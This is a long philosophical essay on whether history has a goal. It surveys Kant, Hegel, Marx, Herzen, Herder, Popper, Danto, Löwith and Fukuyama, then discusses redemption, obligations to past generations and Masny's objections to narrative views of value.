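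Kant wavers on whether the ending is guaranteed. He calls the league of nations a necessary outcome of the misery that states inflict on each other, and he thinks self-interest already pushes states in the right direction, because a state that neglects its culture or restricts its citizens' freedom loses power to its rivals, and war debts keep growing. But he says that experience reveals "something, but very little" of a path to the goal. *Philosophy of History* reads his account as a claim about where history ought to go, and about our being allowed to hope that it will go there. That reading fits his caution better than it fits his talk of necessity. The most natural reading is probably that if nature has a plan at all, this is how it works.

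Kant also sees that his project looks slightly silly, because a history written according to an idea of how the world must go to reach rational ends seems likely to be only a "romance", meaning a novel. He replies that the idea can still serve as a guiding thread, which turns a heap of events into a system and offers a consoling view of the future. It does not replace the work of ordinary historians. It may also help to bring about what it describes, because people who believe in the goal can act to hasten it and rulers may want posterity to remember them for contributing. At most, these arguments show that people who believe in the goal might bring it about, not that history had that goal all along.

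### Freedom and the slaughter-bench

Hegel is far more confident in *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, his lectures from the 1820s. He thinks it is inconsistent to believe in providence but call its plan unknowable. The plan he describes concerns Spirit, roughly mind or reason as it exists in individuals and whole peoples. He says freedom is the essence of Spirit, as gravity is of matter, and history is Spirit's progress in becoming conscious of that freedom. In his account, people in the ancient Eastern empires knew only that one person, the despot, is free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some are free, and kept slaves. The Germanic peoples, under Christianity, came to know that human beings as such are free. It took centuries to apply this to laws and institutions, and Hegel thinks people fully realise their freedom only in a well-ordered state.

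Hegel's mechanism resembles Kant's. Builders use wind, fire and water to make a house, and the finished house keeps them out. In the same way, people who follow their passions build up a society whose laws restrain those passions. Julius Caesar fought to protect his own position against his rivals, and in doing so he gave Rome the one-man rule that Hegel thinks its history required. Caesar saw what the time was ripe for, but did not know the larger purpose. Hegel calls it the cunning of reason that the general idea stays unharmed in the background and sets the passions to work, while individuals suffer the harm.

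Hegel admits that history moves toward its goal through great suffering. He calls history a "slaughter-bench" on which the happiness of peoples and the virtue of individuals have been sacrificed, and asks what the sacrifices were for. He wants his account to be a theodicy, a justification of God in the face of evil. It has to show what the world's final purpose is and that this purpose has prevailed over evil. He thinks that once we understand this, we can see the evil as subordinate and overcome, and reconcile ourselves to it.

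Hegel justifies history by the growing awareness of freedom, not by claiming that later happiness outweighs earlier misery. He says that history is not the theatre of happiness, and that its happy periods are "blank pages". A defender of the sum view therefore can't refute him by showing that the suffering outweighs the happiness. But Hegel has to persuade people that the awareness of freedom is worth so much. The reconciliation he offers is also for the philosopher who looks back, and an Athenian slave gets nothing from the discovery, two thousand years later, that everyone is free.

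Hegel denies that people are mere means to history's goal. They satisfy their own desires along the way, and they share in the final purpose through their morality and religion. He holds that the moral life of a shepherd or a peasant has infinite worth, as much as that of someone with wide knowledge and a grand career. He adds that world history does not affect this inner worth. This is awkward for anyone who wants to locate the value of earlier lives in the story, because it would imply that the shepherd's life would have been worth just as much if history had led nowhere.

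For Hegel, Spirit is the protagonist of history and acts in the form of peoples and states. It is also the author and the main beneficiary, since its aim is to know itself. Human beings benefit too, but mainly those who live late enough to be citizens of a free state. Hegel holds that the ending is guaranteed, and he often speaks as if it had largely arrived.

### Making history in inherited conditions

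Karl Marx kept the idea that conflict moves history forward but replaced Spirit with classes, groups of people who hold different positions in the economy. *Philosophy of History* quotes an 1888 summary by his collaborator Friedrich Engels, who wrote that each epoch is based on how it produces and exchanges goods, and that history has been a series of struggles between exploiting and exploited classes. According to Engels, these struggles had reached a stage at which the proletariat, the class of wage workers, could not free itself from the bourgeoisie, the owners of capital, without ending class rule altogether.

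Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) explains how the French revolution of 1848 ended in a dictatorship under Napoleon's nephew. In it, Marx treats people, rather than providence or Spirit, as history's authors. "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please," he writes, because they act in circumstances handed down from the past. They also often misunderstand what they are doing. The leaders of the first French Revolution dressed themselves up as ancient Romans while they cleared the way for free competition and modern capitalism. Marx thinks they needed the costume to hide from themselves how limited their achievement was.

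In Marx's account, as in Hegel's, people's actions have effects they didn't intend, but Marx expects this to change. He says the coming revolution must take its poetry from the future instead of the past. He compares people who borrow old slogans to a beginner who translates every sentence of a new language back into her own, which a fluent speaker no longer needs to do. The workers would likewise understand their own situation and act on it directly, becoming the full authors of history as well as its protagonists.

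Marx says less about what earlier generations gain from history reaching its goal. He writes that their tradition weighs "like a nightmare" on the living, and that the revolution should let the dead bury their dead. But he honours people who fought and lost. In June 1848 the workers of Paris rose against the new republic, and its forces killed more than 3,000 of them and deported 15,000 without trial. Marx says they lost with the honours of a great world-historic struggle, and that their defeat exposed the republic as the rule of one class over the others. He gives the dead insurgents honour and a place in the story, but he does not suggest that this makes up for what happened to them.

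It is harder to say how sure Marx was of the ending. He writes that workers' revolutions keep interrupting themselves and going back to what they seemed to have finished, until a situation arises that makes turning back impossible. That reads like a prediction of eventual success. But the same chapter mocks the French democrats for pinning their hopes on the elections due in May 1852, as some Christians do on the day of Christ's return, and doing little to prepare for a coup. So even if Marx believed success was guaranteed, he didn't think people could simply wait for it.

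### After the goal

If earlier periods get their meaning from leading to a goal, the final period must be good for some other reason, since it doesn't lead anywhere. For Augustine, that reason is the enjoyment of God, which he thinks is worth having for ever. The secular theories have more trouble giving a reason. According to *Philosophy of History*, Hegel and Marx are both unclear about what happens after history reaches its end, and Hegel's remark about blank pages suggests that there may not be much to tell.

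Kant at least sees the danger that humanity may lose its vitality in such a peace. He regards the union of states as only the halfway mark in humanity's development, and he hopes that some rivalry will continue within the law to keep people active. But his claim that human beings should enjoy only what they have made themselves raises a further difficulty about the last generation. They move into a building that other people built, and most of what they enjoy is inherited. Kant can say that they made it themselves only if "they" means humanity as a whole, including the builders who died before it was finished.

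## Objections to giving history a goal

By the middle of the twentieth century, few academic philosophers still believed that history was moving towards a goal. According to *Philosophy of History*, many readers had come to see Hegel's theory as a glorification of the Prussian monarchy, and only the official thinkers of communist states still took seriously Marx's claim that history has an inevitable outcome. But a theory can be discredited without being wrong, so the arguments against a goal in history are still worth checking.

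### Working for people who come later

Alexander Herzen, a Russian socialist, moved to western Europe in 1847 and saw the revolutions of 1848 fail. His book *From the Other Shore* contains dialogues between a young idealist and an older sceptic. When the idealist says that progress runs through history like a red thread, the sceptic asks whom everyone is working for. In lines quoted in The New York Review of Books, in a review of Aileen Kelly's biography of Herzen, the sceptic compares progress to Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children. This Moloch moves further away as the workers approach and tells them that everything will be beautiful after they are dead. The sceptic calls an infinitely distant end a trap and says people need something nearer, such as a wage or pleasure in the work.

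Part of this complaint applies only if the goal is never reached. The rest still applies to Kant's building, which does get finished but gives its builders nothing. A distant goal isn't objectionable in itself. Edward Jenner predicted in 1801 that vaccination would wipe out smallpox, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The early vaccinators didn't live to see that, but they protected their own patients, which is roughly the wage Herzen asks for.

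Herzen's opponents reasoned that no finite sacrifice is too great for an infinite reward. But if a perfect future has infinite value, so does a plan with even a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing it about. Anyone could then excuse any cruelty by claiming that it might lead to a perfect future.

In a 1968 essay in The New York Review of Books, Isaiah Berlin attributes to Herzen the view that sacrificing the present to distant ends always leads to cruelty and futility. "Always" seems too strong, since parents give up a good deal for descendants they may never meet and many don't regret it, though they choose that sacrifice for themselves.

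The objection can't show that history has no goal. If God or nature has a plan, the plan may be unfair to people who are born early, and Kant comes close to admitting this. Herzen does weaken the use of the goal as an excuse for sacrificing people. His objection applies to a government that starves farmers for the sake of a future society, but not to a historian who says that a failed slave revolt helped to bring about abolition, because the historian isn't sacrificing anyone. Herzen himself never quite gave up the idea of a goal. Berlin says that Herzen expected, to the end of his life, a violent revolution in Russia followed by a just socialist order, and thought the revolution justified even though it might destroy the freedoms he cared about most.

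### Happiness in every age

Johann Gottfried Herder attacked the Enlightenment's idea of progress in *Another Philosophy of History for the Education of Mankind* (1774), ten years before Kant's essay. A learned society had asked which people in history was the happiest. Herder replied that every nation has its centre of happiness within itself, as every ball has its centre of gravity.

Herder reasons that happiness consists in satisfying desires, achieving purposes and overcoming needs, which all depend on where and when people live. A shepherd doesn't want a conqueror's triumph, so if each gets what he wants, nobody can say which of them is happier. Herder also thinks that a nation's virtues tend to come with matching faults. He admires the Egyptians' loyalty and calm but calls them slavish, and he sees looting and oppression around the Roman general's chariot. He accuses Voltaire and Hume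 of measuring every century by their own. He says that people who wanted to find general improvement exaggerated the facts that suited them and kept quiet about the rest.

If Herder is right, the periods of a history can't be scored as 2, 5 and 8, because they share no common scale. That would undermine both the sum view and the preference for a rising history. But he overstates his case. People in every age have wanted their children to live, and for most of history close to half of all children died before growing up. Their parents regarded this as a disaster by their own standards. Herder also treats each nation as a unit, which hides the differences inside it. He himself says that the noble Spartans treated the Helots among them inhumanly, so Sparta's centre of happiness can't have done much for the Helots.

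The Gifford Lectures' *Historicism and the Naturalisation of History* describes similar doubts held by the nineteenth-century Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt. He thought we call an age happy when it resembles our own or when our comfort depends on it. He also denied moral progress, because people in prehistoric lake villages surely already gave their lives for others, and nobody has gone further since. This is a decent argument against the claim that people have become better at heart, but a weaker one against the claim that societies have improved, since a country can build fair courts and abolish slavery without anyone becoming more heroic.

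Herder still sees some direction in history. He compares humanity to a growing tree and to a person passing through the ages of life. In his account, the Greeks built on the Egyptians' work, and the Romans built on both, as part of a divine plan that we can see only in fragments. The Gifford Lectures finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that each age has its own centre. But childhood is good while it lasts and also prepares people for adulthood, so an age can presumably be good in itself and also prepare for later ones.

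A defender of history's goal could use this to answer Herzen by saying that earlier people lived full lives while they helped to build something. But if the shepherd's life was already complete, it didn't need a goal to give it meaning, and giving meaning to earlier lives was a large part of the goal's purpose.

### No libretto

Herzen also doubted that there was any plan. Parthé (2014) explains in *Vivos voco* that one of the two voices in *From the Other Shore* insists that history has no libretto (the text of an opera) and that everything is improvised. If history had a libretto, the voice argues, it would be boring and unnecessary, and there would be "no history, just logic". In a later essay on the reformer Robert Owen, Herzen adds that anyone can contribute a line of verse, and that people can change the pattern in the carpet rather than being needles in the hands of fate.

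The remark about boredom is no evidence against a script, since the real one could be dull. Herzen's better argument comes from his scientific training. Kelly thinks Herzen understood, before Darwin published, that chance and law work together in nature, so that the same situation could develop differently a second time. This makes a fixed path unlikely, but different paths could still lead to the same destination. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that some developments are likely whatever the details. To rule out a goal, Herzen would have to show that large outcomes depend on chance as well as small ones.

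Karl Popper thought he could do this by logic. He uses "historicism" for the view that the social sciences should predict history by discovering its laws or trends. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argues as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
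4. So there can be no science of history that predicts as theoretical physics does.
5. So the main aim of historicism is a mistake.

The second step is crucial. If someone in 1850 had predicted the content of the theory of relativity, she would have discovered it then, and it would no longer have been future knowledge. Popper thinks this is convincing but not a proof. He argues in a proof given elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can calculate its own future results in advance, because it gets the answer only once the result has arrived. He says the same holds for a whole society of predictors. He still allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

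*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. Malthus couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx faced a stranger problem, because his own books were new knowledge that capitalists could use to find out why workers were supposed to revolt and change their practices. Bismarck did something like this in Germany in 1883, when he introduced sickness insurance partly to draw workers away from the socialists.

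Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. A professor could likewise say that students won't know the answers to the questions they can't answer, but this doesn't show that there will be any such questions. The logic is fair, but past surprises make it very likely that there will be more. The article's objection to the third step is stronger. Even if we can't predict everything important, we might still be able to predict some important things, possibly including the end of capitalism. Popper could reply that the end of capitalism is the sort of event that a discovery could hasten or prevent.

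A review of the book in Partisan Review (1959) argues that knowledge changes history only when a society accepts it, and that a society accepts what suits its needs and abilities. Since anyone can observe those needs and abilities, it is possible to project tendencies. But people had needed a cure for bacterial infections for thousands of years, and nothing about that need indicated that one would come from a mould in 1928. Popper seems to have the stronger argument, though it gives a strong reason to doubt every long-range forecast and doesn't prove that they all fail.

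His argument also applies only to people who claim to predict by science. Augustine relied on God's promise, and McDonough thinks the argument doesn't apply to Oswald Spengler, who forecast the decline of the West, because he relied on intuition. But neither gives a reader who lacks the faith or the intuition any reason to believe him. The argument is harder to apply to Hegel, because he claims to find reason mainly in what has already happened.

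Popper has a separate argument that bears on Hegel. In a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, he says that watching one caterpillar develop, however carefully, won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict this because they have seen other caterpillars, but there is only one human history. Arnold Toynbee tried to get round this by comparing twenty-six civilisations, but these are cases of civilisations rising and falling, not of humanity reaching its goal.

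### The war that began in 1618

In May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a castle window. We now say that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, but nobody could have known this then. Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) centers on such sentences, which describe an event by referring to a later one.

Danto imagines an ideal chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including what everyone is thinking, and writes it down immediately. In 1618 the chronicler would describe nobles throwing officials out of a window in Prague, but would not write that the Thirty Years War began that day, however much detail about 1618 the account included.

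Later events change the meaning of earlier ones by making more things true of them, even though what happened stays the same. By 1648, what happened in the castle in 1618 had become the beginning of a finished war. Whether the election victory in Velleman's example was the high point of a career or came just before a collapse also depends on what happened next.

The same is true of whole periods. Suppose the first three periods of a history are worth 2, 5 and 8. The third looks like the result of a long ascent. But if the fourth is worth 1, because the wealth of the third paid for the weapons that ruined everything, then the third was the prelude to a disaster. Its place in the story has changed, though it is still worth 8 to the people who lived in it.

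Danto concludes that a philosopher who announces the meaning of history as a whole is trying to tell a story before it has happened. To know what the French Revolution contributes to history, she would need to know the rest of history, including the future. Unlike Popper's main argument, this objection applies to Hegel. Even if every century up to 1820 led towards the modern state, a collapse of free states in 2300 would make those centuries part of a different story.

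Someone in 1618 could have correctly guessed that a long war was starting. So Danto has shown only that nobody can know claims about history's goal yet, not that they are false or meaningless. His argument also doesn't undermine shorter stories. British campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Later events may add to that campaign's consequences, but they can't change the fact that it succeeded.

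### Salvation without God

Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the philosophers of progress had taken over the Christian story of salvation, in which a single line of events leads to a future fulfilment, and left out God. He thought that Marx had cast the proletariat as the chosen people and the revolution as the last judgment. Herzen had similarly complained a century earlier that radicals had given up religion but "retained all the habits of religion".

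An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Astronomy owes a good deal to astrology, and that doesn't discredit it. But the origin matters when people keep a conclusion after giving up the reason for it. A secular thinker who is as certain as Augustine was about how history will end can't appeal to God's promise, so Löwith is right to ask for another reason.

Löwith's historical claim is less secure. *An illusion with a future* maintains that none of the world's religions contains the idea of progress, and Augustine didn't expect life on earth to keep getting better. So Löwith's case has to rest more on the form of the story, a single line leading to fulfilment, than on what happens in it.

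Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). In the Christian story, he points out, the end breaks into history from outside, whereas progress extends something already going on within it. He also notes that Christians often feared the end of the world more than they hoped for it, which makes their expectation of it an odd source for optimism. He traces the idea of progress to more modest experiences. Astronomers found they needed observations from many generations, and seventeenth-century writers argued that modern authors could equal or surpass the ancients.

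Blumenberg thinks that Christianity left behind the question of what history as a whole means. When the Christian answer lost influence, people used the idea of progress as a new answer and stretched it far beyond the evidence. This account seems the most plausible. It implies that the idea of progress in astronomy or medicine is not religion in disguise, but that much of what Löwith says about Hegel and Marx is right.

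### Who gets the leading part

In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), Jean-François Lyotard writes that people of his age no longer believe in grand narratives, stories that justify science, schools or governments by their contribution to some great development, such as the emancipation of humanity. He had in mind both Marxism and the capitalist idea of progress. According to *Philosophy of History*, he and other postmodern thinkers see a threat of oppression in any set of values meant to cover everything. Jürgen Habermas feared that they were rejecting the Enlightenment's good values along with its bad history.

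Distrust of grand narratives doesn't refute them, and the claim that their age is over seems rather like another grand narrative. But the distrust reflects a reasonable worry. If humanity is the hero of the story, somebody has to speak for humanity, and that person can treat anyone who disagrees as an obstacle to humanity's goal.

The people who gave history a goal were usually European, and they usually made Europeans its heroes. Hegel's story of freedom culminates in the Germanic peoples, and he says that most of Africa has no part in history. In *Provincializing Europe* (2000), Dipesh Chakrabarty describes this view of history as "first in Europe, then elsewhere". It could be used to justify denying people self-government. John Stuart Mill, who defended liberty at home, thought that Indians were not yet ready to govern themselves, and Chakrabarty compares this "not yet" to being kept in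 a waiting room.

Herzen quarrelled with the novelist Ivan Turgenev over the same pattern. Turgenev held that Russia belonged to the European family and could no more leave the European path than a duck could breathe through gills. Herzen answered that evolution had also produced the elephant's trunk and the camel's hump, and that wolves and pugs are variations on a single theme. He thought Russia could go straight from the peasant commune to socialism. Turgenev replied, with some justice, that Herzen, the great enemy of idols, was now bowing down to a peasant's sheepskin coat. Herzen had rejected Europe as the main character of history but was tempted to give Russia that role.

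A defender of Hegel might still claim that freedom has grown through history, but change who advanced it. The enslaved people of the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804, two years after Napoleon had restored slavery in other French colonies. On that evidence, they understood the idea that everyone is free better than the French government did. So the charge about Europe doesn't refute the claim that freedom has grown, but it does more damage to the idea of fixed stages. McDonough notes that, on Marx's theory, the revolution should have come first in England, the most advanced capitalist country, but it came in Russia. If countries can skip stages or go through them in a different order, there is no fixed sequence by which to judge one of them behind.

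### Fukuyama's revival

The collapse of the Soviet bloc persuaded the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama that Hegel had been more or less right. In a 1989 essay and then in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. He meant that the long contest between ideas about how to organise society was ending, not that nothing more would happen. He thought that modern science pushes all countries towards similar economies, and that only liberal democracy satisfies people's desire to be recognised as equals.

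*Philosophy of History* says that Fukuyama's thesis won few adherents, and that people soon thought events had refuted it. Some of those events, such as wars and terrorist attacks, don't refute it, because they don't show that anyone has found a better ideal than democracy. The political trend is more damaging. The monitoring group Freedom House reported a decline in freedom around the world in every year from 2006 to 2024, and China became far richer without free elections. Fukuyama himself wrote in 2014 about how established democracies decay. He can still say that these are setbacks in a long process, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against his thesis. Popper had complained that Marxists protected their theory in the same way whenever a prediction failed.

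In 1999, Fukuyama conceded that history can't end as long as science continues, because biotechnology might change human nature, on which his argument depended. This is very close to Popper's objection.

### Hope without a guarantee

These objections make it hard to believe that history has an inevitable ending, that every society must pass through the same stages, or that anyone already knows the plot. But they also count against confident pessimism. If Popper is right that nobody can foresee what people will learn, then nobody can foresee that they will fail, and Spengler's prediction of decline is no better supported than Marx's prediction of revolution.

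So one can still hold Kant's cautious hope of a lawful peace between states. *Philosophy of History* reads him as holding that experience cannot show whether such a peace will come. Neiman (2023), in *Left Is Not Woke*, similarly argues that progress in general can be possible without being assured, if it depends on what people freely do together.

Mere possibility is a poor basis for hope, since very unlikely things are also possible. Past cases in which people set out to change something and succeeded, such as the campaigns against smallpox and the slave trade, give better support. A historian can judge these cases without knowing how history ends. In both campaigns, people held a purpose and passed it on to their successors, which connected the earlier work to the later success without providence or the cunning of reason.

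## Learning from and redeeming the past

Many of the people who worked against slavery and smallpox died before anyone could tell whether they would succeed. If a history is like a life, what later people did with that work affects how much it contributed to the whole history. Velleman's two main examples of narrative relations in a person's life are learning from a tragedy and turning years of effort into a success. Generations can do both, by learning from the mistakes of an earlier generation or finishing what it started.

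Masny sets out this extension before arguing against it. People can learn from a mistake only after someone has made it, so these links probably occur more often in histories that get better, such as 2, 5, 8, than in histories that get worse. On this view, improvement is typically better than decline, but a history is no better for improving if it does so by luck alone.

### When a later event redeems an earlier one

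Something bad isn't redeemed just because it causes something good. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and it left so few labourers in England that the survivors could ask for higher wages. It would be odd to say that the wages redeemed the plague. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and several governments responded by tightening their rules on testing new drugs. That sounds more like redemption, or at least like making some use of a disaster.

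*Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (Liu, 2024) distinguishes between later successes that redeem earlier losses in a person's life and those that merely result from them. In one example, Ayumi leaves her family and friends to become a songwriter in Los Angeles but doesn't succeed. In the coffee shop where she works, she meets a man who shares her love of outdoor activities, and they are happy together for years. Her move led to the relationship, but the relationship doesn't redeem what she gave up for music. Ding, by contrast, learns from a failed marriage that he handles conflict badly. He changes, wins a promotion and ends up running an international company, which redeems the marriage to some extent.

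Liu concludes that a later good event can redeem a bad one only if the two are linked in a particular way. When the bad event was a mistake, the link is usually a lesson. The lesson must concern what caused the bad event or made it bad, and it must be either necessary for the good event or part of what makes that event good. When both conditions hold, the bad event detracts less from the value of the whole life. The drug laws meet these conditions because they responded to the failure to test thalidomide properly, but the higher wages after the plague do not.

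But Liu requires the link to be a state of the person whose life contains both events. Liu also sets aside misfortunes that people aren't responsible for, because it is unclear whether anyone has the standing to redeem them. (Liu thinks people do, but leaves the defence of this to another paper.) In history, the people who learn from a mistake often neither made it nor suffered from it; for example, the children whom thalidomide harmed did not write the drug laws.

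### Sacrifices for posterity

The extension is more convincing when earlier people were trying to benefit later ones. Economists usually advise us to ignore sunk costs, which we can no longer recover. If a city has spent 50 million on half a bridge and a ferry would now serve it better, the 50 million is no reason to finish the bridge. Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) defends an exception. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), Kelly says that if other people have made great sacrifices for something valuable, one might prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. The value of what they did depends partly on what happens afterwards, so we can still affect it. This preference can't always be decisive, since governments have used the same reasoning to prolong hopeless wars.

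Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, apply a similar idea to the end of humanity. They argue that even if everyone alive agreed to bring about human extinction, the decision would wrong our forebears, who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Some philosophers hold that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs somebody. If Kaczmarek and Beard are right, the decision could still be wrong on that view, even though everyone alive agreed to it and people who never exist can't complain.

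In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, Jeff needs a liver transplant, and Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael as well as harmed himself. Kaczmarek and Beard draw a general principle from this. Suppose someone makes a great personal sacrifice that goes beyond the call of duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. If those others fail to promote that good, they wrong her.

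Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that we betray the trust of people with whom we never made an agreement. Suppose she gives her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund for their children. If they buy a new kitchen instead, she thinks they have betrayed nobody.

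Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray a trust but may be justified in doing so. By trust they mean an expectation that people will respond to moral reasons, including those a sacrifice creates, which doesn't require an agreement. This explains why we owe nothing to people who gave their lives for a bad cause. A soldier who died to preserve slavery may have hoped that others would continue the fight, but his death gave them no moral reason to do so.

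Kaczmarek and Beard also say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that however much good it has already done, it would always be better to get more good out of it. This seems to imply that our debt never ends. Even after ten million years, people who chose extinction would be making the early vaccinators' work slightly less worthwhile than it could have been. Kaczmarek and Beard can answer that the duty also depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice already is and on how much people would have to give up to do more. They also accept that nobody can oblige others to make a greater sacrifice than her own.

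Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes that future people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard do assume that a good life is good for the person who has it, even if she would otherwise never have existed. They point to our gratitude towards Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they are not better off than they would otherwise have been, but their gratitude doesn't seem misplaced. Another explanation is that preventing a nuclear war was good without having to be good for anyone in particular. Kaczmarek and Beard find this unappealing, but anyone who accepts impersonal values can accept it.

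A bigger limitation is that the principle covers only some of the dead. A peasant who fed her children was mostly doing her duty. Conscripts and enslaved people had their sacrifices forced on them, and the builders in Kant's history, who work for later generations without intending to, wouldn't qualify either. So we can't apply the principle to 2, 5, 8 until we know why the first period was so bad. If people gave up comforts to build schools, the good period at the end makes their sacrifice more worthwhile, but if life was bad because the harvests failed, they made no sacrifice.

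Knutzen, who also argues that humanity has unfinished business, doubts that we should appeal to the past to explain why extinction would be bad. He agrees that past injustice gives us reasons to remember the victims and make amends, but he denies that these are reasons to prevent human extinction. He doesn't argue for this at length, but its appeal is easy to see. If a country paid everything it owed to the descendants of people it had enslaved, and its citizens then all decided not to have children, they wouldn't be leaving that debt unpaid.

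This counts against treating our debt to the past as a debt of repair. It is a weaker objection to Kaczmarek and Beard, because Michael wants Jeff to make good use of his liver, not to return it. Still, it would be strange if the main people wronged by human extinction had been dead for centuries. Kaczmarek and Beard don't need to claim this, since they are trying to convince philosophers who have already rejected the more obvious reasons against extinction. They have probably found a real reason, but not the most important one.

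### Generations that never meet

Masny tests the rival accounts by keeping most of a history fixed and reversing the order of the rest. He starts with Slote's view that later goods count for more and Kamm's view that an upward pattern is good in itself. Franz Brentano had already accepted something like Kamm's view as a general principle about value, which he called *bonum progressionis* (the good of progress).

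Masny borrows a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation of humans lays eggs and dies without a trace before the next one hatches, so nobody can help, harm or teach anyone in another generation. In one version, storms and earthquakes become rarer over time and each generation has a better life than the last, while in a second version they become more common and each generation does worse. Slote's and Kamm's views both imply that the improving version is better, but Masny thinks the two are equally good.

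A defender might say that the pattern matters only when generations affect each other, but Masny finds this restriction ad hoc. It also fits badly with Kamm's remark about the lottery win after a bad marriage, where she denies that the bad and the good must be connected.

There may be a better reason for the restriction. If five strangers have lives worth 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, nobody thinks that together they have one rising life. Perhaps the mayfly generations don't have a single history either, in which case Kamm's view wouldn't apply to them. But then her defender has to explain what makes a series of generations one history. The natural answer is that people inherit things from each other and build on them. If so, these connections seem to matter at least as much as whether lives improve from one generation to the next.

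This response doesn't work for the case in which fruit and vegetables slowly become more delicious, because people there share languages, art and science across the generations. A defender could also exclude simple pleasures and say that only the order of other goods matters. Masny replies that this exclusion needs a justification and doesn't help with mayfly generations who gain or lose goods other than pleasure.

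Someone who accepts both restrictions can avoid both cases. But she then holds that order matters only for some goods, and only when generations are connected, which is much narrower than the simple view that later is better or that a rise is good in itself. Masny admits that not everyone will share his intuitions. He takes them to show that improvement is usually, but not always, better than decline, much as death is usually bad but may be good for someone who would otherwise be in great pain.

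Velleman's view handles both cases without any restrictions. The mayfly generations can't learn from each other, and people in the world with the changing food learn equally from earlier generations in both versions.

### Equality found and lost

The narrative view has more trouble with another pair of histories. In Found Equality, people start out very unequal, and each generation is more equal than the last because of a lucky discovery of resources that mainly help the worst-off. In Lost Equality, people start out equal but lose their equality through neglect. Both changes are so slow that nobody notices, or noticing makes no difference. Found Equality still seems better, even though Masny stipulates that people learn from past mistakes and complete past efforts to the same extent in both histories, and perhaps not at all.

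One response is to add corruption to the list of narrative relations. Liu notes that philosophers who hold a narrative view of lives can appeal to corruption to explain why some declining lives are worse, and the neglect in Lost Equality could count as corruption too. Masny asks what corruption, learning and hard-won success have in common. All three connect one event with another, but eating a delicious kale salad the day after stubbing a toe does too, without making up for the injury.

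On Kauppinen's theory, the connections that matter are those that affect a person's success in pursuing valuable goals. But nobody in Found Equality was pursuing equality, so his theory can't explain why that history is better. Masny's dilemma for the narrative view is that its defenders must either keep to a single principle and leave Found Equality unexplained, or add enough relations to explain it and give up the single principle.

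The demand for a single principle seems a little strict, since Masny himself accepts a list of impersonal values without saying what equality and the variety of species have in common. But the list of narrative relations needs some limit, or its defenders could add a new relation whenever a case counted against their view.

The two cases also differ in more than the order of events, because people gain equality by luck but lose it by neglect. If they instead lost it because the resources ran out, through nobody's fault, the preference for Found Equality would be much weaker, and Masny himself says that the order shouldn't matter when only luck is involved. So the badness of neglect seems to explain most of the intuition, and Masny builds his own account on it.

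Whether Masny's objection succeeds also depends on where the equality in Lost Equality came from. If people had fought for it, their descendants wasted that effort by neglecting their equality, and Velleman could count that waste as bad without adding anything to his view. But if people had always been equal without having to work for it, no effort was wasted. Losing their equality through carelessness still seems bad, so Masny's objection succeeds in that version of the case.

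### Other people's misfortunes

Masny's deepest objection concerns learning from the past. According to Velleman, when a person learns from her own tragedy, the lesson can cancel its harm to her life. Masny grants this for the sake of argument. But we have learned a great deal from centuries of discrimination against women and racial minorities, including what it is like to live under oppression and how much people can achieve by acting together. It would be implausible, and rather insulting, to say that our lessons cancel what our ancestors suffered.

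A distinction that the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams takes from Roderick Chisholm helps to explain why. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*, she asks whether a good God could permit evils so terrible that they give us reason to doubt whether the victim's life could be worth living. She distinguishes balancing off an evil, by adding enough good elsewhere, from defeating it, by making it part of a good whole, as an ugly patch of colour may contribute to a beautiful painting. Learning from a tragedy, as Velleman describes it, looks like defeating it, while reading the encyclopedia afterwards only balances it off.

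Adams adds that defeating an evil in the world as a whole is different from defeating it in the life of the person who suffers it. She imagines a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child. She thinks it would make things worse for him to learn that God accepted this in order to create the best available world, because it would suggest that God didn't care about him. Adams believes that God can defeat such evils within each person's life, through intimacy with God after death. Later generations cannot do this for people who have already died.

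The German philosopher Max Horkheimer made the same point to his friend Walter Benjamin, who thought people could rescue something of the past by remembering defeated struggles and taking them up again. In a 1937 letter quoted in *Historiography and Remembrance* (Bohn, 2019), Horkheimer wrote that people who have been beaten to death "are truly dead", and that anyone who thinks the past is still entirely unfinished has to believe in the Last Judgment. Benjamin answered in his notes that remembrance can complete unfinished happiness and make finished suffering unfinished. Horkheimer seems right about the suffering, so the narrative view of history fails if it depends on lessons cancelling other people's misfortunes.

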